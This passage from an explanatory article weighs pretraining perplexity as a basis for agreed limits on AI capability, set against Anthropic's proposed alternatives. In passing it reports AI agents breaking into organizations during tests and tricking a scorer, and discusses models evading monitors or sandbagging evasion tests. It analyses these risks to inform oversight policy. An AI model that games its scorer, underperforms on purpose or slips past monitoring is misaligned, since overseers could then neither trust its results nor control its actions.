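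OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed agreed limits on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would require safeguards before each step up. They want to limit AI relative to people, but a loss of 0.76 doesn't correspond to any level of human ability. Testing how well programmers guess the next piece of a program would reveal little about how well they write one.

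### What the measure gains

Unlike the AGI score, perplexity has no human ceiling, so a model's loss can keep falling long after its predictions are better than any human's. Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist can weigh the substance an experiment produced and report the amount, but a model reading the report has to predict that number from the description of the experiment.

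Measuring perplexity doesn't require choosing which human tasks count as intelligence, a choice that Chollet and Hendrycks's team both had to make. Anything that helps a model predict the text, including regularities that no psychologist has named, lowers its perplexity.

A developer can also measure loss early, before reinforcement learning has turned the model into an agent that can use a computer. Kaplan agrees that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Many of the other tests, such as hacking exercises and freelance projects, need a nearly finished model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organizations during tests of this kind, so a warning before such tests would be valuable.

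The computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act does not account for better training methods, which get more ability out of the same computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus therefore considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computation, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

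### The sharp fall in 2026

OpenAI's figures also suggest that limits could soon matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the values for 13 models. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a developer about two years and nine months at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

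People disagree about what caused the change. One commenter, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The commenter suggests the company may simply have fixed whatever was wrong, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. If so, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The commenter does not claim to have proved this, but thinks other explanations should have to do better. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

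The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of code. Developers have also trained recent models more heavily on code, so a model could get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. The fall still matters, but an agreement that treated 0.70 as a precise threshold for danger would rely on one company's small sample.

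### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan's most basic objection is that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the reply, lists his figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
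|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points, although their losses are almost the same. If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.90 before building these models, it would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The result doesn't depend on Anthropic's version of the index, because Epoch AI gives o1 and o3 similar public scores of about 143 and 147.

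Loss did track capability between models whose later training was more similar. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, and neither was a reasoning model like o1 or o3. This fits Kaplan's view that loss is a good research tool but a poor limit. Mowshowitz's observation that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also fits that view, since it means OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason at length. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

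The second drawback is that developers can change the number by adjusting the training or the format of the test. In an extreme case, a developer could make a model halve the probability of every likely piece of text and spread the other half thinly over nonsense. This would raise its loss by ln 2, or 0.69. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of 1.39, which is worse than GPT-3.5's, but its top prediction would nearly always be the same as before, and the developer could reverse the change at any time. An inspector with access to the model would probably notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

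Even honest companies can't compare their numbers directly, because each measures loss on its own code. They also divide text into pieces differently. If one company's pieces are twice as long as another's, each contains more information and is harder to predict, so the first company's model can have a higher loss even if both models compress the same file equally well. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve alongside OpenAI's, but only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

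Finally, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief quotes him. One plausible reason is that pretraining rewards a model for matching text, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever produces a high score, which can include cheating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to trick a scorer. If the limit led companies to use more reinforcement learning, it could make models more reckless without making them much less capable.

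### How much a limit might slow progress

The third drawback would matter less if a limit on pretraining still slowed AI a good deal. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the effect using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's Epoch Capabilities Index score from its loss after pretraining and its release date. The date term shows how much models improve while loss stays fixed.

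That part was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. The first figure is 52% of the second, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading private models, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. Developers would need nearly two years to make the progress they now make in one, which would give people working on monitoring that extra time.

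The formula fits the data well, and the result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or mixed text instead of code. This makes OpenAI's choice of code less worrying, at least for downloadable models. However, losses on individual collections of text did not always agree so closely, and OpenAI uses only one collection.

Ivanov is unsure that the estimate applies to private models, and Kaplan's figures give a reason for caution. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 6.5 points higher than o1, released in December 2024, at almost the same loss. The downloadable models took about a year to gain as much. Developers had only recently learned to train reasoning models, so the pace may have been unusually fast. But Ivanov's data come from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would have a strong reason to move that money and effort into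 reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up.

### Which abilities appear at which value

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection when OpenAI published its figures. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Researchers could often predict how far the loss would fall, but had to wait and see what a model with that loss could do. Pachocki's forecast has the same weakness. He expects transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but a hospital can't use that range to decide whether to prepare for better hacking or for a new pathogen.

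A limit can still be useful without such knowledge. If every large fall in loss has brought surprises, developers have a reason to stop and check after each one. Deciding where to stop is difficult, because someone who set the first limit at 0.70 would be assuming that nothing uncontrollable appears at 0.72.

Loss is also an average over a large amount of text, so a model could become much better at something dangerous without a noticeable change in its loss. Suppose one piece in a thousand depends on recognizing a security flaw, and a new model raises the probability of those pieces from 1% to 50%. Its loss falls by ln 50 divided by 1,000, or about 0.004. At the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since February 2026, ordinary progress would produce the same change in nine days. Developers could calculate a separate loss for text about security, but they would then have to choose which subjects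 to watch, as they do with other tests.

Perplexity still depends on people, even though it doesn't measure human performance. People wrote most of the text that models learn to predict, so a low loss mainly reflects knowledge of things people write about. OpenAI narrows the test further by using its own code. The DNA model Evo 2 also learns by prediction, and its developers could measure its perplexity on genomes, but a limit defined on computer code would not cover it or the grain trader, which predicts prices. A shared limit on perplexity would cover only language models, though other kinds of system can also be dangerous.

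### Anthropic's alternative

On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own loss figures or explain why it thought the measure was poor. Kaplan did both. According to oaoage, he proposed combining measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and other companies.

Two of these are more closely tied to particular dangers than perplexity is. If a model can carry out an unauthorized task without the monitoring system detecting it, its developer can't rely on that system, whatever the model's loss. The test result depends on the monitor as well as the model, so better monitoring can make the result safer even if the model stays the same. This is useful for an agreement like Pachocki's, which depends on whether monitoring has kept up. Measuring the speed-up of research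 gives some warning of the feedback loop that Good and Yudkowsky described.

These measures have weaknesses that loss does not. A capable model might deliberately do badly on a test of evasion. A model fresh from pretraining is less likely to do this, because nobody has yet trained it to pursue goals, so the main worry with loss is that the developer will cheat. The speed-up of research is also hard for outsiders to verify. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on it, saying the information could help other developers move faster. Publishing a loss curve also helps competitors, but it requires releasing only a few numbers.

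Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had earlier proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. It also described a plan to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside Anthropic, with about as much access as the company's own risk assessors. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays mentions outside checks.

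Such evaluators could also make perplexity more useful by testing every company's models on the same text, written after the models' training data ended, and correcting for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. Ivanov did both for downloadable models. These steps would make the scores comparable and some kinds of cheating harder, but the scores would still not reveal reinforcement learning.

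Pachocki's and Kaplan's proposals are compatible, since Pachocki's limits would already draw on measurements other than loss. Much would depend on how companies combined the measurements. If they averaged them, a model that was poor at most things but excellent at evading monitors might pass. If crossing any one limit required a stop, a limit on loss could have caught GPT-4.5 and a limit on capability could have caught o3. That rule would also stop some harmless models, and companies in a race would be tempted to set every limit high.
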